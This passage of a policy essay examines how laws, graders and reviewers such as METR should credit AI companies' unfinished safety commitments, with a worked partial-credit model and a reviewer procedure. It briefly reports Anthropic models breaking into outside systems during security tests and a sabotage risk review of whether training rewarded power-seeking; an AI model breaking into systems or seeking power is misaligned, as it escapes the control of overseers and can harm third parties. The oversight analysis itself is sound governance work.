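The table applies the rules to four versions of the example. New York's rules match California's on these points but will apply only to releases from January onward.

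| What the company did | EU Code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Its framework requires the classifiers on every route before release | Breach | Breach |
| Its framework sets a goal of finishing by 31 January | Breach unless the risk is acceptable without them | Probably no breach |
| It dropped the requirement from its framework on 31 October | Breach unless the risk is acceptable without them | Probably no breach if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |
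| It claims that the classifiers already cover every route | Breach if the claim is in the model report | Breach unless the claim was made in good faith and reasonable |

The answers about a required safeguard and a false claim follow closely from the wording of the rules, while those about goals and late changes are interpretations.

SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. A company could argue that a goal is not a protocol, or that complying with a goal means making a reasonable effort to reach it. The attorney general could reply that the law has no exception for the word "goal", and that a company that describes planned classifiers as how it manages a risk has made them part of its framework. The company's argument seems stronger if the company has clearly told readers that it may miss the goal, as Anthropic does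 with its roadmap.

Even so, calling something a goal doesn't exempt what a company says about it. Anthropic's policy requires the company to report the goals it misses, and that requirement is much more like a protocol than a goal. The company could therefore be in breach for hiding a missed goal, even though missing it was not a breach. Telling the public that a goal was on track after abandoning it would also be misleading.

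The rule on changes gives companies another way to avoid a breach. The example company could drop the requirement on 31 October, release the model the next day and publish the new framework on 30 November. A court might decide that the old framework applied until then, because the law requires developers to follow their published framework. But the text doesn't expressly require a company to publish a change before acting on it.

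Under the state laws, a company that makes a firm promise takes on a legal risk that a company with only goals avoids. This could discourage useful promises, although customers and staff may still want them. The EU Code has less of this problem because it mainly tests whether the risks are acceptable, and a company can't pass by calling a necessary safeguard a goal. The Code's weakness is that the company first judges the risks itself, and a small office then has to decide whether to challenge that judgment.

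### METR's two reviews of the same report

Outside reviewers also have to decide how to treat promised improvements. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about the danger that a model could automate research and development, especially in AI. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models.

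METR wrote two reviews. One judged the report as it stood on 27 April, and the other judged it as if Anthropic had made the expected changes. In the introduction to both, METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first, because it covers the report "as originally received".

The main promised change was a correction to a staff survey. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. It reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. But five had first given answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic had followed up with them. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it would be more accurate to say that one of the five did not answer directly and the other 15 employees put the chance below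 50%.

METR treated the error as a significant issue with the information in the report. In the second review, which assumed the correction, METR raised no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence. But both reviews found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, because the correction would not fix the reasoning.

The lowest answer employees could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1%. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and doubted that people can judge accurately how much AI affects their work. Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it.

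METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied largely on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research, rather than on Anthropic's argument. Its agreement therefore does not show that Anthropic had made its case.

The correction needed only a sentence or two. METR sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on 25 March, but the error was still in the report a month later. When METR (2026) posted the reviews in May, it said it still expected the public report to change and didn't confirm that Anthropic had made the correction. METR promised to publish another review if the final changes affected its opinions.

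METR also reviewed two versions of Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, the first dated 11 February and the revision 3 March. METR (2026) again directs readers to the review of the earlier version. In a 2025 pilot, by contrast, Anthropic revised its report and METR revised its review several times as they exchanged information, according to METR (2025). That probably improved the report, but it makes it harder for readers to judge how good Anthropic's work was before METR helped.

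METR gives credit for evidence that a company supplies privately. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) downgraded one concern, whether training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power, from significant to minor after Anthropic shared more results. An automated check had failed on 4% of the tasks, but staff had done a basic review of those by hand. The PCAOB similarly accepts later evidence about earlier work. Anthropic had already done the checks, whereas the survey correction was still a promise. The drawback is that the public can't see evidence supplied privately.

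Publishing two reviews takes the reviewer more time, but it gives the company credit for improving without hiding what it first submitted. This approach would work for safeguards as well as for text. A reviewer could judge the example company's protection as of 1 November, then publish a second assessment of what the protection would be if the classifiers covered every route. METR also set a fixed assessment window, 16 February to 16 March, for its wider study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

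### How graders score plans and practice

Several groups publish grades for AI companies, but they don't all measure the same thing. For the winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, asked a panel of experts to grade eight companies in six areas. The experts considered both company documents and evidence of what companies did, then gave letter grades on the American scale, which the institute averaged. They had no fixed deduction for an unfinished plan.

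Anthropic got the highest overall score, a C+. No company got more than a D for "existential safety", which includes whether a company has a credible strategy for controlling AI systems much more capable than people. A better plan could raise a company's grade in that area before the company had built the controls. That is reasonable for a danger that may not exist yet, but it means the overall grade combines current protection with preparation for the future.

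Wang and colleagues used a stricter rule in their 2025 study *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored 16 companies on eight promises, giving credit only for actions the companies had publicly disclosed, not for making the promises. On the promise to secure model weights, the average score was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. But a zero doesn't prove that a company had no security, since it may have had good reasons to keep the details secret.

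A panel could raise the example company's grade for a clear, funded plan to extend the classifiers, while a score for disclosed actions would not change until the company reported that the extended classifiers were running. Neither method can show that the classifiers work unless someone tests them. A reader who wants to know how safe the model is today should look for the scores on current practice rather than the overall grade.

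### Proposals to block training or release

Under current law, members of Congress can ask a company to wait for a safeguard, but the request isn't binding. On 2 September 2026, after Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems during security tests, Representative Greg Casar wrote to Dario Amodei to ask whether the company would hold off on comparable training runs or deployments until METR had finished reviewing the incidents (Casar, 2026). He also complained that Anthropic had not said whether it would keep pursuing AI that improves itself before it had guardrails to prevent a recurrence.

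Anthropic had assured Casar that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the behaviour. Casar replied that no outsider could check this while the company withheld its logs. Even if Anthropic was right, those safeguards were not protecting the systems where the incidents happened.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the same month, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It had not become law by early December. A ban on a type of system would stop a company even if it had finished every safeguard it promised. That may be right if no known safeguard is good enough, but it would also give the company less reason to finish the safeguards it promised.

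Amodei's November outline for legislation is closer to a rule about unfinished safeguards. It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. The government could block training or release until matching safeguards exist. In the example, a federal evaluator could try known dangerous requests through the business service and hold the release there until the classifiers stopped enough of them, regardless of the company's January date.

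The outline also suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. A fixed wait gives evaluators time to find problems, but a company could let the days pass without finishing its safeguards. Congress could avoid this by making 60 days a minimum and requiring an evaluator to confirm them before the wait ends.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic has an interest in rules that its smaller rivals would find expensive to meet. Congress could reduce that advantage by applying the rules only to companies above a revenue threshold, as California does, and by having the government rather than the companies write the tests. The government would also need enough qualified evaluators, or a safe model could wait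 months to be tested, much as drug makers wait for the FDA to confirm repairs they have already finished.

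## Putting a weight on an unfinished commitment

The federal evaluators in Amodei's outline would often have to decide how much to count something that a company has promised but not done, as METR did with Anthropic's survey correction. A safety framework could settle this in advance by adopting one of three rules:

- *No credit until verified.* The reviewer ignores a safeguard until someone has checked that it is in place and working.
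- *Partial credit.* The reviewer estimates how far the promise will reduce the risk over a set period, allowing for delay and disappointment, and counts that much.
- *Conditional permission.* The reviewer gives no credit now, but lets the company proceed within limits that reduce the harm in the meantime. The company gets full permission at a later gate, once someone has verified the safeguard.

Suppose a company releases a model for twelve months. It promises to add a monitoring system by the end of month six and says the system will cut the risk of serious misuse by 80%.

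### How to calculate partial credit

The reviewer multiplies three numbers:

credit = share of the period covered × probability of delivery × effectiveness once delivered

The *share of the period covered* is the share of the period's risk that falls after the safeguard starts running. If the risk is the same every month, a safeguard that starts halfway through covers 50%. The *probability of delivery* is the chance that the safeguard starts running on that date everywhere it should, so a pilot doesn't count. *Effectiveness* is the fraction of the risk that the safeguard removes while it runs, allowing for people who try to get round it.

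If the safeguard could arrive on several dates, the reviewer multiplies coverage by probability for each date and adds the results.

| Delivery | Probability | Share of the year covered | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of month 6 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| End of month 9 | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Not within the year | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 35% |

The reviewer also doubts the company's figure of 80%, and thinks the system is equally likely to cut the risk by 80% or by 40%. The expected effectiveness is then 60%, so the credit is 35% × 60%, or 21% of the year's risk.

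Even if the company kept its promise perfectly, the system would remove only 40% of the year's risk, because it would run for half the year. The reviewer counts 21 of those 40 percentage points and discounts the other 19.

The 21% is an average of quite different results. There is a 30% chance that the system removes 40% of the year's risk, a 40% chance that it removes 20%, a 10% chance that it removes 10%, and a 20% chance that it removes nothing. The calculation also assumes that the delivery date is unrelated to how well the system works. A company that rushes to meet its deadline may build the weaker version, but in this example even an extreme link between timing and quality lowers the credit only to 20%.

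The completion date affects the credit more than proof of the system's effectiveness does. Moving both possible dates three months earlier would raise the credit to 33%, while keeping the original dates and proving that the system would achieve the full 80% would raise it only to 28%.

### Releasing now or waiting

If a year of full release without the monitoring system has an expected harm of 100 points, then under the forecast above, a full release now has an expected harm of 79 points.

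The company could instead wait until someone has verified the system. If checking takes no time and the company may release the model with either version of the system, the model would be available for 4.2 months on average, and would cause 14 points of harm.

Under conditional permission, the company could serve only vetted customers until the system is ready. Suppose these customers account for a third of the model's normal use but only a tenth of its risk, and that the permission ends after month 9 if the system still isn't running.

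| Choice | Expected harm | Expected use, in months of full access |
|---|---|---|
| Full release now | 79 | 12 |
| Release only after verification | 14 | 4.2 |
| Limited release now, full release after verification | 20 | 6.6 |

Waiting prevents 65 points of harm but gives up 7.8 months of use, a real loss if the model helps doctors or engineers. Compared with waiting, the limited release adds 6 points of harm and 2.4 months of use. If the reviewer used a stricter gate and allowed a release only when tests showed the full 80% cut, waiting would lead to only 3.5 points of harm but also only 2.1 months of use.

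Companies do sometimes delay releasing a model. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety. But Rojas points out that a delay like Anthropic's current one leaves existing models on sale.

### For and against each rule

Under the no-credit rule, the reviewer considers only what is already running, so a company can't improve its result with persuasive promises. Auditors judge financial controls this way at year end, and the Pentagon scores its contractors similarly. Two reviewers with the same evidence should usually agree, and the company keeps its full incentive to finish. But the rule is hard on long projects, because a company a week away from finishing a difficult safeguard gets the same result as one that hasn't started. If the model would do a lot of good, holding it back for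 that week, or for six months, may also do more harm than the missing safeguard would.

Partial credit uses information that the no-credit rule discards. Anyone who estimates harm over a year has to guess what will change during it, and the formula makes those guesses visible. A critic who lowers the chance of delivery by month 6 to 30%, and moves the difference to no delivery at all, can recalculate the credit as 12%. But the company supplies most of the information and gains from a high credit. It also gets the whole benefit on release day, and can't give it back if the system isn't delivered by month 6.

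Averages are also a poor guide to catastrophes. Good and bad luck roughly even out over hundreds of small frauds, but if the danger is a single attack that kills thousands of people, the one-in-five chance of having no protection all year deserves more attention than the 21%.

Conditional permission protects people even if the forecast is wrong, because the limits apply whether or not the safeguard is ever finished. It also gives the company a financial reason to finish, as the asset cap did for Wells Fargo. But it depends on someone being willing to refuse at month 6, when customers rely on the model and the company has hired staff to serve them. AI companies today mostly decide for themselves when to lift the limits, so they can lift them early. The limits can also fail. For example, the contractors who used Anthropic's models without biological classifiers were supposed to be a screened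 group.

### When the rules lead to different decisions

The choice of rule matters only if the company can't freely release the model without the safeguard. The table shows the decision on release day for different limits on harm over a year.

| Most harm the framework accepts | No credit until verified | Partial credit | Conditional permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 points | Full release | Full release | Full release |
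| 85 points | Wait | Full release | Limited release |
| 70 points | Wait | Wait | Limited release |
| 5 points | Wait | Wait | Wait |

With a limit of 5 points, the company would need a better safeguard, because even the stronger version of this one leaves harm at 20 points a year.

Reviewers would struggle to use this table with today's frameworks, because companies rarely state such a limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Without a limit, a reviewer can calculate that a promise is worth 21% but can't tell whether that is enough.

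A company gets the most partial credit when a fix is almost finished, which is also when it loses the least by waiting. Suppose the monitoring system has a 95% chance of running within a month, and tests have shown that it cuts the risk by 80%. The credit rises to about 70%. But the company would probably lose only one month of sales by waiting, so it has a weak case for releasing the model before the system is running.

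The ranking of the rules can also reverse if the risk grows during the year. Users might find more dangerous ways to use the model, or the company might connect it to more tools. Suppose the harm without the safeguard is 25 points in the first quarter, then 50, 75 and 100 in the next three. Because most of the year's 250 points fall after month 6, expected coverage rises to 50%. The credit rises from 21% to 30%, even though the expected harm after credit more than doubles, from 79 points to 175.

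If the framework accepts up to 110 points of harm a year, a reviewer who gives no credit and looks only at release day would see a rate of 100 and approve the model. A reviewer who gives partial credit and looks at the whole year would refuse. The no-credit rule is therefore strict about promises, but it can miss increases in harm after release unless someone repeats the assessment. Conditional permission includes a second assessment, but if the limits don't work, a gate at month 6 comes after 75 points of harm.

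Theft of model weights needs separate treatment because security added later can't recover them. The reviewer has to count the risk in the month when the theft could happen, even if the resulting attack would come much later.

### Where the probabilities come from

A reviewer can estimate the chance of delivery from the company's own record, from similar projects or from independent judgments. Similar projects are a good place to start, because people who focus on the details of their own plan tend to underestimate how long it will take. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the inside view. *Reference class forecasting* replaces it with an outside view:

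1. Find a group of similar projects that are already finished.
2. Work out how their results were distributed, for example how many were late and by how much.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Kahneman learned this from his own mistake, which *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) uses to explain the method. He was on a team writing a school curriculum, and its members expected to finish in about two years. When Kahneman asked a colleague how similar teams had done, the colleague remembered that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight. The colleague had known the other teams' record when he made his own estimate, but hadn't thought to use it.

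*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) applied the method to 25 road projects. About eight in ten had overrun their early schedules. At that stage, planners needed to add 26% to the estimated time for an even chance of meeting a deadline, and 75% for an 80% chance. Once a project was ready for builders to bid on, the additions fell to 8% and 26%. A reviewer should therefore compare a vague goal with early schedules and a funded design with later ones.

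If the monitoring system ran as late as the early road schedules, it would have a 50% chance of arriving by about the middle of month 8 and an 80% chance by the middle of month 11. Its chance of arriving by the end of month 6 would be about 20%, not 60%. A reviewer who assumed that each group of projects finished at the late end of its range would get a credit of roughly 15%.

Information technology projects are a closer comparison for software than roads are. *Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) reviews earlier studies of these projects, including a combined analysis of ten surveys published between 1984 and 2002, which found an average schedule overrun of 22%. An overrun of that size would delay the monitoring system until month 8. But a separate survey of auditors found that 30% to 40% of projects had escalated badly, and these ran 133% over schedule on average. That would delay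 the system until month 14, after the end of the year. The share of projects that escalated badly is therefore much more useful to the reviewer than the average overrun.

Software teams may also work faster now than they did in 2002, especially with help from AI. Flyvbjerg and colleagues advise forecasters to adjust the result only with strong evidence that a project is better or worse than its predecessors, because adjustments can bring the original optimism back. A working prototype on the company's real systems might justify an adjustment, but a manager's confidence would not.

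AI companies' own promises are the closest comparison group, but there is little usable data on them. Wang and colleagues found public evidence that, by the end of 2024, companies had met an average of 53% of the specific points in their promises to the White House. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. But the promises had no deadlines, so a reviewer can't use these figures to estimate how likely a safeguard is to arrive by month 6.

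Independent estimates can draw on knowledge that past projects don't provide, such as knowledge of the company's systems. Budzier and Flyvbjerg mention a review of 15 studies that found no clear winner between expert judgment and formal models in software forecasting, so a reviewer has reason to use both. The reviewer should ask several people separately, including engineers who would do the work but whose pay doesn't depend on the release. Each person should give an exact percentage, to avoid the problem METR found in Anthropic's staff survey.

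Anthropic could also ask the outside reviewers of its risk reports to forecast whether it will meet its roadmap goals, and publish their forecasts next to its own. Under its current policy, these reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they get the reports with almost no redactions.

### Why five goals are not enough

Anthropic's archive of past roadmap goals is the best public record of this kind. It lists five goals, of which Anthropic graded four as successes and one as only partly achieved. It also shows that at the start Anthropic was "highly confident" about the data-retention report and the launch of its security projects, but had only "moderate confidence" in the jailbreak goal and parts of the constitution goal.

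Meeting four out of five goals doesn't establish that Anthropic meets 80% of its goals in general. If each goal had the same chance of success and the results were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from 28% to over 99%. If a reviewer counted the security projects as a miss because Anthropic later postponed part of the work, the record would be three out of five, and the interval would run from 15% to 95%.

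Suppose a company that had succeeded on four of five goals promised the monitoring system by month 6, and the reviewer gave no credit for later delivery. Given the interval for the company's record, the credit could be anywhere from 8% to 30%. Reporting 21% without that range would imply far more precision than five goals can support. With 24 successes in 30, the interval for the record would narrow to about 61% to 92%.

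A longer record would still be a poor guide if the past goals were easier than the new one. Anthropic's completed goals mostly produced documents and prototypes, and the company had chosen them to be achievable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says the people planning the roadmap asked who would need to be involved in each goal and whether those people thought it was doable. This is a sensible way to set goals, but the success rate is weak evidence of how the company would do on work it left off the list because it seemed too hard.

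Anthropic graded its secure-environment study generously, which adds further uncertainty. A reviewer should therefore calculate the record under both generous and strict readings before using it.

### Strict rules and easier goals

A company that loses something whenever it misses a published goal can protect itself by publishing fewer goals, choosing easier ones or wording them vaguely. This is a serious problem for the no-credit rule, because a company that will get nothing for its plan has little reason to publish it. Partial credit rewards companies for publishing plans, but also for exaggerating the chance that the plans will work.

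Karnofsky also worries that staff who think a required safeguard is unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. He compares setting goals to running a 5K, where he would get a better time if he tried to beat his personal record rather than the world record. He points out, as do Williams and Freund, that the old pause commitment also put pressure on Anthropic's judgments about risk.

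These are good reasons to let companies choose ambitious but realistic goals for their own work, but weaker reasons to credit an unfinished goal as protection. A realistic goal may help a company do better, but setting one doesn't change what the company has done so far.

Vague wording is already common under voluntary rules. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to commit to "developing" safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. This may be practical when nobody knows which safeguard will work. But a reviewer can't estimate how well an undescribed safeguard will work, so vague promises should get little credit even under the partial-credit rule.

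One reply is that a reviewer can reward candour separately. The company would get no credit in its risk assessment for an unfinished safeguard, but would get a better mark for candour if it published a clear plan, gave honest odds and reported its failures. METR's two reviews of the same Anthropic report work a little like this.

The reply is fairly convincing for reporting failures, since bank and environmental regulators are already more lenient with some firms that find their own faults. A framework could treat a missed goal as an ordinary delay if the company reports it within a week, and as a breach if a reviewer discovers it.

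Hard goals are more difficult to encourage. Suppose the reviewer rewards companies for accurate forecasts, using a standard scoring rule that penalizes the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result. A company that honestly gives an easy goal a 95% chance can expect a penalty of about 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a hard goal it gives a 50% chance. Even an honest company therefore does better by publishing the easy goal.

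The reviewer can reduce this problem by choosing the list of subjects, such as theft of model weights, jailbreaks and internal monitoring. Every company would have to report what it has in place and what it plans to do on each subject. If a company had no plan for one of them, the reviewer would record "no plan", so the company couldn't improve its record by staying silent. The reviewer could then compare forecasts only between goals of similar difficulty.

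The size of the reward also matters. A company that could lose months of sales will probably ignore a good mark for openness if it is only a line in a report. But if the mark can win permission to release a dangerous model, companies will write plans to get it, and those plans will again act as a regulatory shield. Rewards such as faster review of finished work, or lighter penalties for honest errors, seem safer because they don't expose anyone to the risks of a missing safeguard. A framework can therefore reward candour separately from protection, but such rewards mainly encourage companies to tell the truth about the work. To get companies to do the hardest work, the framework needs limits that end only when they finish it.

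### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer can combine the rules as follows:

1. Copy the exact wording of the commitment and give each safeguard in it a status, using the scale described earlier.
2. Give credit as current protection only for what existed on the evaluation date and someone has verified.
3. Estimate the risk with that protection, both today and over the whole period. If both are within the framework's limit, the company doesn't need credit for its promise.
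4. If the risk is too high and the harm would be severe or irreversible, don't use expected credit to approve the release. Make the company wait, or set limits that already work and bring the risk within the framework's limit.
5. Forecast delivery from similar projects, then adjust for the company's record and independent estimates. Calculate a low, middle and high credit.
6. For smaller, reversible harms, use the low figure to decide whether to allow the release. In other cases, use the range only to compare plans and set the date of the gate.
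7. Name the evidence the company must produce at the gate, the person who will judge it, and what happens automatically if it is missing.
8. When the date arrives, test the safeguard and record the result beside the original forecast.

In step 4 the reviewer gives no partial credit for unfinished safeguards against the gravest risks, even if the arithmetic favours a release. However careful the forecast, people are unprotected during the months before the safeguard is in place. This rule will sometimes delay a model that would have done no harm, but the reviewer can shorten the delay by testing the safeguard quickly.

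The table shows what the reviewer would record for the monitoring system, assuming the harm would be severe and the company accepts a limited release.

| Entry | Monitoring system |
|---|---|
| Exact promise | Monitoring on every route to the model by the end of month 6 |
| Status and evidence | Finished design; the reviewer has seen the specification, and nothing is running |
| Credit as protection today | None |
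| Claimed and estimated effect | Company claims 80%; reviewer expects 40% or 80% |
| Delivery forecast and its sources | 60% at month 6, 20% at month 9, 20% not within the year; software projects and two outside estimates |
| Expected credit over the year | 21%, with a range of 8% to 30% |
| Limits until the gate | Vetted customers only, with checks that nobody else has access |
| Evidence needed at the gate | Tests with known dangerous requests on every route |
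| Who decides | A named evaluator with no financial interest in the company |
| If the evidence is missing | Vetted access ends after month 9 |
| Changes | Every new date or wording, with the old version and the reason |
| Result | Actual delivery date and measured effect, to fill in later |

The company should be able to correct factual errors in this record, but not delete an old forecast or replace a missed date. If the monitoring system arrives in month 9 and cuts the risk by 40%, the next reviewer should see both numbers before deciding how much to believe the company's next promise.
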